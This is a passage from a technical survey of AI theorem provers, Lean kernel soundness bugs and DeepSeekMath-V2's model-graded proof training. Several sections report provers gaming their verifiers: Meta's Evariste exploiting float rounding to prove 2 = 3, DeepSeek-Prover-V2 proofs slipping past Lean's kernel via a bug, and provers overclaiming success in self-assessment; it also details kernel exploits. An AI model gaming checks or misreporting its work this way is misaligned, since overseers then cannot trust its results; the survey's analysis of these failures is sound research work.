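The advantage from reinforcement learning did shrink with more attempts in a later experiment. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover*, trained a prover from the same base model as DeepSeek's and then applied GRPO to it. With 32 attempts, the score rose from 57.5% to 60.5%, but with 3,200 it rose only from 62.7% to 63.1%, a difference of about one problem on a test of 244. The model also began to use Lean's `try` command more, which lets a proof continue when a tactic fails. The average number of uses per proof rose from 1.5 to 5.2. Lean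 still accepted these proofs as valid, but they were longer and less varied. DeepSeek's advantage at the largest budget was only about seven problems, so the two results don't settle whether this kind of training extends what a prover can do.

### Searching for unfamiliar goals

Cutting a proof at its first error also makes tree search possible. Each accepted tactic becomes a node in a tree, and the system can resume from any node, including one in the middle of an earlier attempt.

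Deciding where to resume is difficult because version 1.5 has no critic and the reward for a finished proof arrives only when the search is over. The researchers therefore reward novelty, giving an attempt R = 1 if it adds at least one new node to the tree and R = 0 if it only reaches goals already there. Two tactics that leave the same goals share a node, so rewording a step gets no reward.

At each node s, the search picks the option a with the highest value of

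W(s, a) / N(s, a) + √(2 ln Σ N(s, ·) / N(s, a)).

An option is either to move to a child node or to write a new ending from s itself. W is the sum of past rewards for that option, and N is the number of times the search has chosen it, with older results given less weight in both. A result's weight is multiplied by 0.99 with each later choice, so a reward from 100 choices ago counts about 37% as much as a new one. Older results count for less because a node that led to many new goals early on may no longer lead to any.

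With 102,400 attempts per problem, the full search solved 62.7% of the miniF2F test problems. Independent attempts solved 60.2%, and search without the novelty reward solved 61.1%. Leaving out either the discount for old results or the comment with the open goals removed most of the benefit. The best published score, 63.5%, came from twice as many attempts, split between proofs with and without written reasoning.

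A new goal isn't necessarily useful, so the search can earn rewards indefinitely for irrelevant algebra. Xin and colleagues suggest training a critic to judge unfinished proofs. Their next system instead had a large model plan the proof in advance.

### An outline with gaps

Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) observe in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* that general language models reason well about mathematics but struggle to write complete Lean proofs. So they asked DeepSeek-V3, a general model with 671 billion parameters, only for an outline. The model worked through the problem in ordinary language and wrote a series of `have` statements, each stating an intermediate claim with `sorry` in place of its proof.

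A 7-billion-parameter prover then fills the gaps. Let Γ be the theorem's assumptions, G its conclusion, and h₁ to hₙ the claims in the outline. The prover works on each claim as a theorem of its own, with the earlier claims as extra assumptions:

Γ, h₁, …, hᵢ₋₁ ⊢ hᵢ, for each i from 1 to n,

where ⊢ means that the statement on the right follows from those on the left. If the prover succeeds every time, the system puts the pieces together and Lean checks the result as one proof.

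The claims also serve as practice problems. The researchers add them to the training set in two forms, with and without the earlier claims as assumptions, and run expert iteration on them. As with AlphaProof's variants, a hard theorem supplies easier, related problems.

The pipeline's most valuable output was a few hundred proofs of theorems that the small prover could prove only in pieces. Ren and colleagues joined each proof to DeepSeek-V3's reasoning and trained a single 671-billion-parameter model on the result, so that it would learn both to plan proofs and to write them in Lean. They then trained the model with GRPO, again rewarding proofs that Lean accepted. Early in this stage, the model's proofs often didn't follow its outline, so the researchers added a penalty for final proofs that left out the planned claims. They report that this improved accuracy, especially on complex theorems.

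### One outline worked through

The paper prints an outline and full proof for a problem from the 1992 olympiad, both written by the trained model. The integers p, q and r satisfy 1 < p < q < r, and (p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1) divides pqr − 1. The task is to show that (p, q, r) is (2, 4, 8) or (3, 5, 15). With the last claim abbreviated, the outline is:

```
have h2 : p ≥ 2  := by sorry
have h3 : q ≥ 3  := by sorry
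have h4 : r ≥ 4  := by sorry
have h5 : (the conclusion of the theorem)  := by sorry
sorry
```

Lean can check an outline before anyone has filled the gaps. It treats each `sorry` as if it were a proof and confirms that every claim is well-formed. If the last line is a real tactic, Lean also checks that the claims together imply the theorem:

Γ, h₁, …, hₙ ⊢ G.

This step makes a list of claims a decomposition of the theorem, because without it the claims could all be true and have nothing to do with G. In this outline, the last line is another `sorry`, so Lean has not yet checked this step. The full proof replaces that line with `exact h5`, which works because `h5` is the theorem itself.

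The outline therefore barely divides up the problem. Its first three claims follow immediately from 1 < p < q < r, and the fourth contains all the difficulty. Gemini's sketches for AlphaProof Nexus often had the same fault. Lean accepts such outlines because it checks whether the claims together prove the theorem, not whether they are easier to prove than the theorem.

The useful decomposition comes inside the proof of h5. Since the product divides pqr − 1, there is an integer k with

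pqr − 1 = k(p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1),

and k is positive because both sides are. The ratio of pqr to (p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1) is largest when the three numbers are as small as possible, and for 2, 3 and 4 it is 24/6 = 4. As pqr − 1 is slightly less than pqr, k must be below 4. That leaves three cases:

- **k = 1.** Multiplying out gives pq + pr + qr = p + q + r, which is impossible for numbers this large.
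- **k = 2.** If p = 2, the left side is odd and the right side even. If p is 4 or more, the ratio is at most (4/3)(5/4)(6/5) = 2, so k would be less than 2. So p = 3, and the equation becomes (q − 4)(r − 4) = 11, which gives q = 5 and r = 15.
- **k = 3.** If p is 3 or more, the ratio is at most (3/2)(4/3)(5/4) = 2.5. So p = 2, and the equation becomes (q − 3)(r − 3) = 5, which gives q = 4 and r = 8.

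The Lean proof follows the same route, though it often proves the inequalities with `nlinarith`. Before it splits into cases, it proves "k = 1 or k = 2 or k = 3" from 0 < k ≤ 3. If the model had omitted k = 2, that step would have failed, since "k = 1 or k = 3" doesn't follow. After the split, Lean keeps a goal open for each case until a tactic closes it. So a decomposition in Lean can't leave something out unnoticed. An overseer who splits up a question in ordinary language has no such guarantee. The proof also has to deal with factors missing from the model's written plan. Since 11 is also (−1) × (−11), the proof must rule out q = 3 and r = −7.

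Lean doesn't check the written plan, which contains mistakes. For k = 2 and p = 4, the plan factors the equation as (2q − 3)(2r − 3) = 23, when it should be (2q − 6)(2r − 6) = 22. The plan's conclusion that this case has no solutions is still correct, and the Lean proof establishes it in a different way.

### How much the outlines help

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 was a large improvement. The 671-billion-parameter model solved 82.4% of miniF2F's test problems with 32 attempts per problem and 88.9% with 8,192. It also solved 49 of the 658 Putnam competition problems in PutnamBench, with 1,024 attempts per problem. The smaller version solved 13 others, although one of its printed proofs relies on `apply?`, a command that only searches for a possible step.

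Outlines don't account for all of the improvement, because several other things changed too. The model is nearly 100 times larger than version 1.5, its training set is bigger, and it writes far more text per attempt. When it writes its reasoning first, its answers on miniF2F average about 6,750 tokens (a token is roughly a short word), compared with 760 when it writes Lean directly. Without written reasoning, the model scored 78.3% on miniF2F with 8,192 attempts and solved 16 PutnamBench problems with 1,024 attempts. The 7-billion-parameter version with written reasoning scored 82.0% on miniF2F, far above version 1.5, which is the same size.

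The best evidence that the outlines help comes from the miniF2F validation set. During training, DeepSeek-V3 and the small prover together solved 90.2% of its problems, about as many as the final large model solved. But those problems were also used in training, and Ren and colleagues don't report how many the small prover would have solved with the same number of attempts and no outlines.

A similar scheme worked less well for Lin and colleagues. They had OpenAI's o1-preview write a proof, extracted an outline from it, and had DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 fill the gaps. This solved 76 of the 244 validation problems, while DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 alone solved 158. Only one of the 76 was a problem the prover hadn't solved alone. A bad outline can turn an easy problem into several awkward ones, and if the prover fails on any of them, the whole attempt fails. DeepSeek trained the prover in its own scheme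 on subgoals of this kind, which may explain much of the difference.

### More statements or more search

Goedel-Prover, from a group led by researchers at Princeton, uses plain expert iteration on a very large set of statements, with no outlines and, in its main version, no reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues trained two models to translate problems into Lean in different styles and ended up with 1.78 million Lean statements. The first round used proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. In each of the eight rounds, the current prover made 16 attempts at every statement, and the group retrained the base model on one accepted proof per solved statement. The resulting prover solved 57.6% of miniF2F's test problems with 32 attempts at each, compared with 50.0% for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. It also solved over 800,000 of the training statements.

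Checking proofs took a lot of computation at this scale. For the full set, one round of attempts took six hours on 64 H100 graphics processors, and verification took ten hours on 8,000 ordinary processors. That is about ten seconds of processor time for each of the 28 million proofs.

Lin and colleagues also report that the style of a translation affects whether a prover succeeds. They found that training on both styles beats training on either alone by about one point on average. Their two examples, however, contain translation errors. In the first, the prover solved one translation of a problem in 14 of 16 attempts and the other in none. In the second, the scores were 5 and 0. Both translations the prover never solved are false as printed. One introduces the number a twice, so its conclusion concerns a different a from its assumptions. The other assumes that log₁₀ x is negative and concludes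 that x lies between 0 and 1, but Lean's library defines the logarithm of a negative number as that of its absolute value, so x = −0.5 is a counterexample.

In *InternLM2.5-StepProver*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) used their computation for search instead. Their prover proposes one tactic at a time, like GPT-f. Over several rounds, it used 21,364 CPU-days on about 82,000 translated problems, proving 10,880 and disproving 3,195, or 17% in total. These solved problems took only 1.5% of the computing time, an average of 34 minutes each. The prover worked on each of the others for about seven hours without proving or disproving it.

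The number of solved problems falls roughly exponentially with proof length and, over part of the range, with computing time. Wu and colleagues call these trends log-linear and infer that the remaining problems need longer proofs and much more time. But the trends describe only the problems that the prover solved, so they don't measure how many more it would solve with a larger budget. Some of the remaining statements may have no proof or disproof that any search could find.

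Their critic is a good example of training on individual steps. It learns from pairs of goals to pick the one closer to a finished proof. Some pairs come from a single accepted proof, where the later goal counts as better, so a proof that passes through ten goals gives 45 pairs. In other pairs, a goal on the successful path counts as better than a neighbour from which the search found no proof. Those labels can be wrong, since the neighbour may also have a proof. When half the searches used the critic, the score on miniF2F rose from 59.4% to 65.9%. The proofs found in training averaged 4.4 steps with the critic and 1.7 without.

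### Open provers in 2026

The table lists each prover's highest score at a fixed number of attempts, with that number in parentheses. For the first DeepSeek-Prover, the developers also report a cumulative score of 52.0% on the miniF2F test set. For InternLM2.5-StepProver, each attempt is a full tree search. The groups used slightly different versions of both benchmarks, so small differences between scores mean little.

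| Prover | miniF2F test | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover | 50.0% (65,536) | not reported |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 63.5% (204,800) | not reported |
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | 65.9% (256) | 6 of 640 (2) |
| Goedel-Prover | 64.7% (25,600) | 7 of 644 (512) |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671 billion parameters | 88.9% (8,192) | 49 of 658 (1,024) |

Provers that work one step at a time are still competitive in 2026. One by Wang and colleagues solves 80% of miniF2F's test problems. Planning has also spread from mathematics to software verification, where *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) uses hierarchical proof search.

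Specialized open provers now face their strongest competition from general models with public weights. For example, DeepSeek V4 Flash did better than the specialized Leanstral 1.5 in Meta's h1 experiments. In h1, DeepSeek V4 Flash repairs its proofs using Lean's error messages, which DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 discarded when it cut a proof at the first error.

Repairs also fit into the training loop. A failed proof, its error messages and a corrected version that Lean accepts make a training example, and Lean checks the correction as strictly as any other proof. Such examples could teach a model to recover from mistakes, which proofs that succeed at the first attempt don't show. They would also make some use of theorems that the model nearly proves, whereas ordinary expert iteration discards every failed attempt.

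## When Lean accepts the wrong thing

Every training loop so far counts a proof as correct if Lean accepts it. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar, who had co-written a proof checker called Candle, published a Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. Mathematicians have failed to settle that conjecture for nearly a century. Lean and an independent checker both accepted the proof, but it is wrong.

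So Lean can accept the wrong thing, and how much this matters depends on where the error lies. The rules of Lean's logic might be inconsistent, the program that applies them might have a bug, or the theorem in the file might differ from the one its author had in mind. Kumar's proof exploited a bug in the program. People have found several more such bugs since then, mostly with language models. Misstated theorems are an older and far more common problem.

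### The rules on paper

Lean's logic is a form of type theory, in which each proposition is a type and a proof is an object of that type. Broekhoff (2025), in a talk on Lean at Radboud University, reports that the logic is consistent if ordinary set theory with inaccessible cardinals is also consistent. Inaccessible cardinals are infinite sets so large that the ordinary axioms can't prove they exist. Few mathematicians doubt that set theory with these cardinals is consistent.

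This result concerns a description of the logic, and the kernel people run may not match it. Lean 4 added several extensions to the kernel. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026) is a LessWrong post signed by Max, a security researcher, and Thomas, a Lean programmer. Thomas would like a written specification of Lean's type theory, because for now the implicit definition is "whatever the kernel accepts". Thomas also considers inductive types, the kind of definition Kumar's proof abused, a vulnerable part of Lean.

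### How to check a proof from a stranger

A Lean file can contain programs as well as proofs, and Lean runs those programs while it reads the file. Mathematicians use these metaprograms to add notation and tactics. But a metaprogram can also construct a definition or theorem and pass it straight to the kernel, skipping the checks that Lean makes on ordinary text. It can also interfere with the kernel itself, since both run in the same process.

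Simpler tricks don't need a metaprogram. In *A better Lean checker*, a thread on the Lean community's chat, Rute (2025) points out that a file can redefine the plus sign to mean multiplication. Lean will then accept a theorem written as 1 + 0 = 0. This is valid, because the theorem now means 1 × 0 = 0, but the usual tools gave no warning. Rute asked Lean's developers for an official tool that would re-check the proof, list its axioms, and compare its statement with a trusted copy.

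They now recommend a tool called comparator, which does much of this. The user supplies a trusted file with the statement. Comparator runs the untrusted file in a sandbox, exports the resulting proof as plain data, and compares the exported statement with the trusted one. The kernel checks the exported data, so the untrusted code never runs alongside the kernel. For more assurance, a user can also run the proof through nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

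### Two faults in one week

On 22 July 2026 the developers released Lean 4.32.1 to fix a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A definition should contain no free variables, which are names left over from another context that no longer refer to anything. The kernel checked this for theorems and ordinary definitions but not for opaque definitions, whose contents Lean hides from later proofs. A malicious metaprogram could exploit this to make the kernel accept a proof of `False`, from which every statement follows.

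This fault added little to what an attacker could already do. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel, where an attacker already had more direct ways to cheat. Comparator runs the two in separate processes, so the fault didn't affect its users.

Kumar's purported disproof of the Collatz conjecture appeared three days later. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by three and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Kumar's file was written with AI assistance and contained no `sorry`.

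The fault behind it concerns inductive types, which a user defines by listing the ways to build their members. A natural number, for example, is either zero or the successor of another natural number. An inductive type is nested if it appears inside another type in its own definition, as when each node of a tree holds a list of smaller trees. Lean's kernel handles a nested type by generating an auxiliary type without the nesting. Some types have phantom parameters, which none of their members use. These parameters were missing from the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked the expressions given for them in the file, and an ill-formed one could lead to a proof of `False`.

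Only a metaprogram could trigger this fault, because Lean rejects the same definition if someone types it in as ordinary text. Comparator didn't help this time, because the bad definition was still there after the export and comparator gave it to the same faulty kernel.

Nanoda checks phantom parameters properly, but it still accepted the proof. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a post on the discussion site Tildes, skybrian quotes the explanation by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator. An unrelated fault in a week-old version of nanoda made it wrongly accept the expression that Lean's kernel never inspected. The fault had been public for about a week, and Bailey's program already had a fix. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report.

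On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. The developers had a fix within an hour, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced a new release the same day. In their post, Max and Thomas describe the affair as a cheeky stunt to launch Kumar's company, and add that everyone who reviewed the proof, including Anthropic's Claude, could see that it was a cheat.

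Other proof assistants have had the same problem. Lawrence Paulson acknowledges soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other systems in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic post about Kumar's proof. People using Claude Opus 4.6 found seven kernel faults in Rocq (formerly Coq).

### What a wider search turned up

Lean's developers then reviewed the kernel themselves. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), dated 10 August, lists twelve kernel changes. Five fix soundness faults, including the two from July, and another fixes a possible one. Most of the rest add checks. Only two of the five faults affected comparator users: the one behind the Collatz proof, and a mistake in recognizing when a type might be a proposition.

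Eleven days later, another release, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), fixed three more ways to prove `False`. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three, using the company's internal models.

The first involved equality. Lean's kernel often has to decide whether two expressions are equal by definition, and its test is conservative, so it sometimes misses a true equality. To save time, the kernel stored its successes and combined them. Once it had confirmed A = B and B = C, it accepted A = C without running the test. This is the same transitivity that GPT-f used to prove 3 + 2 = 5, but here it meant that the kernel could reject A = C and later accept it, depending on what it had checked in between. A crafted file used this to create a definition whose parts were inconsistent with each other.

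Another fault was in the test for whether an expression is a proposition. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so the kernel must prevent data from being extracted from a proof. Otherwise someone could store 0 in one proof and 1 in another, extract both, and conclude that 0 = 1. For certain malformed expressions, the test returned "not a proposition" when it should have rejected them, and the kernel then skipped its check against extracting data.

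The last one was in how Lean manages memory, not in its logic. Lean counts the references to each object in memory so that it can free the space when none remain. The counter has 32 bits and wraps around after about 4.3 billion. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could force this, corrupt the kernel's memory and produce a proof of `False`.

The table shows which safeguards would have caught each fault. Lean4lean is another kernel, written mostly in Lean itself.

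| Fault | Comparator with Lean's kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free variables (Hulin) | catches it | not reported | not reported |
| Phantom parameters (Kumar) | misses it | current version catches it | misses it |
| Stored equalities (Selsam) | not reported | catches it | not reported |
| Test for propositions (Selsam) | not reported | misses it | probably catches it |
| Counter overflow (Selsam) | not reported | catches it | not reported |

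### How much a second kernel helps

De Moura replied to the Collatz proof by saying that checking with an independent kernel still works, because Kumar needed two distinct bugs in two programs. He added that people who rely on this check need current versions of both programs.

The argument is very strong for honest mistakes. If a faulty proof had a one in a thousand chance of getting past each kernel, and the chances were independent, it would get past both one time in a million. But someone trying to cheat can deliberately look for a fault in each kernel and write one proof that exploits both, as Kumar's did. That is still harder than finding a single fault, but it becomes easier as language models get better at finding faults, and the cheater needs only one such proof to succeed.

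The chances aren't fully independent either. Nanoda has the same mistake as Lean's kernel in the test for propositions, so a single fault made both accept something wrong. Lean4lean shares the fault behind the Collatz proof because its treatment of inductive types is a port of the original. Lean Kernel Arena is a site that tests Lean kernels against one another. Its page *Checker "lean4lean"* describes lean4lean as not really an independent implementation, and *Checker "sonanoda"* describes sonanoda as an experimental variant of nanoda. A long list of kernels can therefore contain few independent ones.

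Still, the record supports de Moura more than it refutes him. Of the four faults with a reported result, the current nanoda catches three, and lean4lean probably catches the fourth. None of them would have got past all three checkers if nanoda and lean4lean were up to date. But with a week-old version of nanoda, all three would probably have accepted the Collatz proof.

Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, has also written a different kind of check, a tool that translates inductive types into simpler definitions. It catches both exploits that an OpenAI agent built from the fault in stored equalities. Mario Carneiro and others hope to prove lean4lean correct in Lean. Nested inductive types, where Kumar's fault was, are among the last parts they have left to formalize.

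### Compiled code and very long proofs

Some false proofs get past Lean without any fault in the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that the security company found while testing a code-review tool with GPT-5.6. Lean's `native_decide` tactic lets a proof rely on the result of compiled code, which runs much faster than the kernel can calculate. The logical definition of one text-handling function made a slice taken from far beyond the end of a text empty, but the compiled version returned the entire text. A proof could use both results to conclude that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and then use that contradiction to prove anything.

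More than a year earlier, Niels Voss had warned in Rute's thread that Lean's compiler is much more complicated than its kernel and far more likely to have bugs. But a proof that uses `native_decide` has to declare an extra axiom, so anyone who lists the axioms can see that it depends on the compiler. AlphaProof's check that a proof uses only the three standard axioms would have rejected this proof.

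People can spot a trick like this more easily in a short file than in a long one. Trail of Bits compares its few lines with Anthropic's 13-million-line Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. Thomas, too, worries most about exploits hidden in huge proofs.

Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether an AI-generated false proof will be mistaken for a correct one. For Max to win, such a proof must appear within a year of their post, pass comparator, and survive at least 48 hours of discussion that includes two experienced Lean programmers. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtle error in the statement.

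Max expects this to happen because companies will train models on Lean proofs, and reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. Thomas agrees that models will find more faults and try to use them, but argues that a forged proof must survive many different inspections after it passes the kernel. Programmers can load the exported proof into a fresh copy of Lean, where the attacker's code can't run, and examine every definition in it. For example, they can print each definition as ordinary text and have Lean read it back. The bad definition in the Collatz proof fails that test immediately. Thomas admits to having thought less about false statements than about false proofs.

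### Faults that training found

As far as is known, people found the faults in Lean's kernel by looking for them, usually with a model's help. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) credits the discovery of Selsam's three to "AI adversarial testing". Max isn't sure that this describes all of OpenAI's reports, and suspects that some of the faults may have turned up when a model in training exploited them. The difference matters for expert iteration because a prover in training tries millions of proofs without being asked to find bugs, and the loop reinforces whatever the checker accepts.

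The clearest case comes from Meta's Equations environment. Lample and colleagues initially let it compare constants using ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which rounds its results. Evariste discovered this, reached 100% accuracy, and could prove any statement at all. One of its proofs shows that 2 = 3:

```
2 = 3
e^2 = e^3                        apply exp to both sides
e^(e^2) = e^(e^3)                apply exp again
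−e^(e^2) = −e^(e^3)              change the signs
e^(−e^(e^2)) = e^(−e^(e^3))      apply exp again
0 = 0                            numerical evaluation
```

Every step but the last is valid, because each produces a line that is true exactly when the one above it is. The two numbers in the fifth line are different, but the larger is only about 10⁻⁷⁰³. Both are far too small for the computer to represent, so the software rounded them to zero.

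Another proof starts from the cosine of π/2. Its exact value is 0, but the software calculated it as about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷. The environment ignored differences that small. Evariste took the square root three times, which brought the number up to about 0.009, large enough to count as non-zero. It then worked back to 0 ≠ 0. From there it could prove that any A equals any B, since A × 0 = B × 0 and the rules allow division by anything that isn't zero.

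Lample and colleagues fixed the rounding problem by allowing automatic evaluation only for fractions and whole numbers, which a computer can compare exactly. Equations was a custom environment without a small proof-checking kernel, so the case is weak evidence of how easily a model would break Lean's. It does show that a prover can find such a weakness just by trying to prove theorems, since nobody had told the model about rounding.

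DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did something similar with Lean itself. According to Rute's thread, some of its proofs used only ordinary tactics, including `apply?`, but triggered a bug that stopped Lean from adding the theorem to its environment, the record of everything it has accepted. The kernel never checked the theorem, but the proof still passed. People had believed that only a metaprogram could make Lean skip a theorem this way.

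Ren and colleagues' paper includes a proof that uses `apply?`, which supports the report. The 13 extra PutnamBench problems credited to the smaller model therefore need re-checking.

Many people said DeepSeek should have used lean4checker, an official tool that rechecks everything in the environment with the kernel. Rute points out that lean4checker would have found nothing wrong, since it didn't check whether the theorem was there. Comparing the result with a trusted statement would have exposed the problem.

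It is less clear how far training had taught the model to do this. Rute compares it to reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit a flaw in its reward, and stresses that a model can do this without a devious plan. Bailey wondered whether the bug had made the model worse or only inflated its scores. Another member of the chat, who had written a stricter checker called SafeVerify, replied that a model that sometimes outputs invalid proofs is already worse.

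Bailey also doubted that developers could run the strictest checks during training, because re-checking a whole environment takes too long. This limits how far de Moura's argument applies to provers. Checking with a second kernel is practical for one important theorem, but much less so for the 28 million proofs in a single round of Goedel-Prover's training. A prover may therefore be trained with a weaker checker than the one later used to check its best results.

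### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

None of these safeguards helps if the formal statement mistranslates the original English problem. Kernels check a proof only against the formal statement, so every kernel should accept a valid proof of a mistranslated theorem. Comparator can't help either, because the mistake is in the file that the user trusts.

Many of these errors come from Lean's conventions, such as the subtraction rule that weakened miniF2F's 2001 olympiad problem. For natural numbers, Lean evaluates 4 − 6 as 0, so 4 − 6 + 2 equals 2. Mathlib also defines division by zero to give zero. Someone who knows the mathematics but not these conventions can read a flawed statement and see nothing wrong.

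The error can also lie outside the theorem. A Lean file can declare variables and assumptions that later theorems depend on. If those assumptions contradict each other, a theorem may look correct but have a trivial proof. Rute (2025), discussing AI-written proofs, mentions inconsistent variables placed before the theorem as one of the simpler tricks, though it had been rare until then.

Proof search makes the problem worse, because a prover is more likely to prove a statement that an error has made easy. Suppose a list has 400 open problems and 20 of them contain such an error. If a prover solves half of those 20 but only 1% of the other 380, it will report about 14 solutions. Ten of those will be to the wrong problem, even though 95% of the problems were stated correctly.

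This is why DeepMind needed experts to compare each Lean statement with the original conjecture before it could claim to have solved the nine Erdős problems. A low error rate in the collection would not have been enough. For the same reason, Max and Thomas want mathematicians to be as suspicious of new formal definitions as they would be of new axioms.

### Asking a model whether a translation is faithful

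Goedel-Prover used 1.78 million formal statements, too many for experts to read, so Lin and colleagues relied on two automatic tests. The first checks that Lean can parse the statement, with `sorry` in place of a proof. In the second, the Faithfulness and Completeness test, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general language model from Alibaba, judges whether the statement captures the original problem with all its assumptions and conditions. The model judged each translation four times, and the researchers discarded translations that received fewer than two "appropriate" judgments.

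A statement can therefore pass when only two of the model's four judgements are favourable. Suppose a translation is wrong and the model approves it 30% of the time. If the four judgements are independent, the chance of at least two approvals is about 35%. Lin and colleagues also produced eight translations of every problem with each of their two translation models and chose at random among those that passed. If all eight from one model were wrong and each had an independent 35% chance of passing, at least one would pass about 97% of the time. So the test is much less effective on problems that the translation model always gets wrong.

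Real judgements aren't independent, because they come from the same model. If Qwen hasn't learned that Lean's subtraction stops at zero, it will probably miss the error all four times. More votes reduce the effect of random mistakes, but not of mistakes the model repeats.

Of about 928,000 problems, 760,000 got an approved statement from each translation model, 123,000 got one from just one model, and only about 5% got none. This success rate is suspiciously high given that DeepMind's experts judged only 60% of its autoformalizer's olympiad translations correct, although most of the 928,000 problems are easier than olympiad problems. Lin and colleagues' own printed examples also include two false translations, which is another reason to doubt the rate.

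A mistranslated statement with a valid proof still teaches correct steps, as it did for AlphaProof, so a rough filter may be good enough for training. But a single error can matter in a benchmark result. Goedel-Prover at first appeared to have solved eight PutnamBench problems. Lin and colleagues withdrew one after a discussion with the benchmark's creators revealed that its Lean statement was wrong, so the published figure is seven.

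## DeepSeekMath-V2: the loop with a model as grader

Goedel-Prover relied on a language model to judge translations, but Lean still checked every proof. DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025) does without Lean. The team trained a model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, using a second model's grades as the reward. The problems don't have to be translated, so a mistranslated statement can't spoil the result, but the training depends on a grader that makes mistakes.

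A simpler method is to reward a model for a correct final answer, but flawed reasoning can produce one, and many proof problems have no final answer to check. Shao and colleagues add that models trained this way often call a proof valid when it has obvious flaws, so a grader needs its own training.

### Training the grader on expert scores

The researchers collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. An existing DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, because its first drafts were short and full of errors. Experts in mathematics then scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with small errors or missing details got 0.5, and one with a fatal error or a serious gap got 0.

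The grader reads a problem, a proof and the scoring guide. It writes an analysis, which lists any faults it finds and ends with a score s′. If the experts gave the proof a score of s, the grader's reward is

1 − |s′ − s|,

as long as the analysis follows the required format. For a proof that the experts scored 0, a grader that gives 0.5 gets a reward of 0.5 and one that gives 1 gets nothing. The formula penalizes accepting a worthless proof exactly as much as rejecting a perfect one. The two mistakes may not be equally harmful, since a prover in training can learn to repeat any bad argument that the grader accepts.

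Under the scoring guide, a proof that relies on a result from another paper must also prove that result. Such a rule is useful because a model can make up citations, as Gemini did in its sketches for AlphaProof Nexus.

### Checking that the faults are real

This reward depends only on the score. Suppose a proof divides by a number that might be zero, and the experts give it 0. A grader could miss the division, object to a valid induction, and get the full reward for a score of 0. If a prover then used the analysis to revise its proof, it would rewrite the induction and leave the division uncorrected.

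Shao and colleagues therefore added a second check, called meta-verification. Experts scored some of the grader's analyses on whether the reported faults existed and justified the grader's score. The researchers trained another model, the meta-verifier, to predict the experts' scores. They then multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a correct score backed by invented faults earned little or nothing.

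With this change, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier measured the quality, so part of the rise may mean that the grader had learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly. Meta-verification also does little about faults that the grader misses, because it checks the faults that an analysis reports.

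Lean's error messages need no such check.

### Rewarding the prover

The prover starts as a copy of the trained grader. DeepSeek then trains it with GRPO, the method already used for its Lean provers, using the grader's score in place of the result of Lean's proof check.

When the researchers asked the prover to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim success even if the separate grader easily found flaws. They made honest self-assessment part of the task. After each proof, the prover writes its own analysis and gives itself a score s′. The grader gives the proof a score s, and meta-verification gives the prover's analysis a quality score q. The reward is

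R = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · q,

again only if the format is right. If the analysis is of full quality (q = 1), the extreme cases are:

| Grader's score for the proof | Prover's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A prover with a bad proof gets a higher reward if it admits the faults than if it claims success, and the highest if it fixes them before it finishes. However, the formula rewards agreement with the grader, which is not quite the same as rewarding honesty. If the grader misses a fatal error and gives the proof 1, a prover that points out the error and scores itself 0 gets 0.76, while one that scores itself 1 gets the full 1. The prompt includes the warning "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!", but in training that is true only of the faults the grader finds.

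### Keeping the grader ahead

As the prover improves, its mistakes become harder to spot. This doesn't matter with Lean, since the kernel applies the same rules to every proof. A learned grader has to improve too, and for that it needs new proofs with reliable scores, which take experts longer and longer to produce. At first Shao and colleagues sped up the experts' work by showing them several of the grader's analyses for each proof. Later they automated the scoring:

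1. The grader writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. For every analysis that reports a fault, the model carries out m meta-verifications. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of them confirm it.
3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault holds up, the proof gets 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

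The procedure works because many readings are more likely to find a fault than one, and because confirming a reported fault is easier than finding it. The grader then trains on the resulting scores, so it learns to reach in one reading a verdict that used to take many. AlphaZero's network learns from its search in much the same way, and iterated amplification depends on a similar step.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the experts entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the procedure's scores agreed well with expert judgement, though they give no figure in the main text.

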